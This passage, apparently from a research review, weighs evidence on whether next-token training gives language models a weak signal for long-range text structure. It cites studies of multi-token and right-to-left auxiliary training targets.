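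For ordinary text, the evidence suggests that next-token training gives a weak or slow signal for learning long-range structure, rather than none. Wu and colleagues found that corrections from later tokens already improve normally trained models, especially larger ones, and none of the added targets in Czinczoll and colleagues' main comparison reduced the next-token loss. If next-token training had missed a lot of predictable long-range structure, a target that supplied it should probably have made the text easier to predict, unless anticipating later text harmed next-token prediction enough to cancel the benefit. However, most of the targets reach only a few tokens ahead. The right-to-left summary can reach the end of a document, but Mahajan and colleagues measured only task performance, not whether the models represented distant events earlier.
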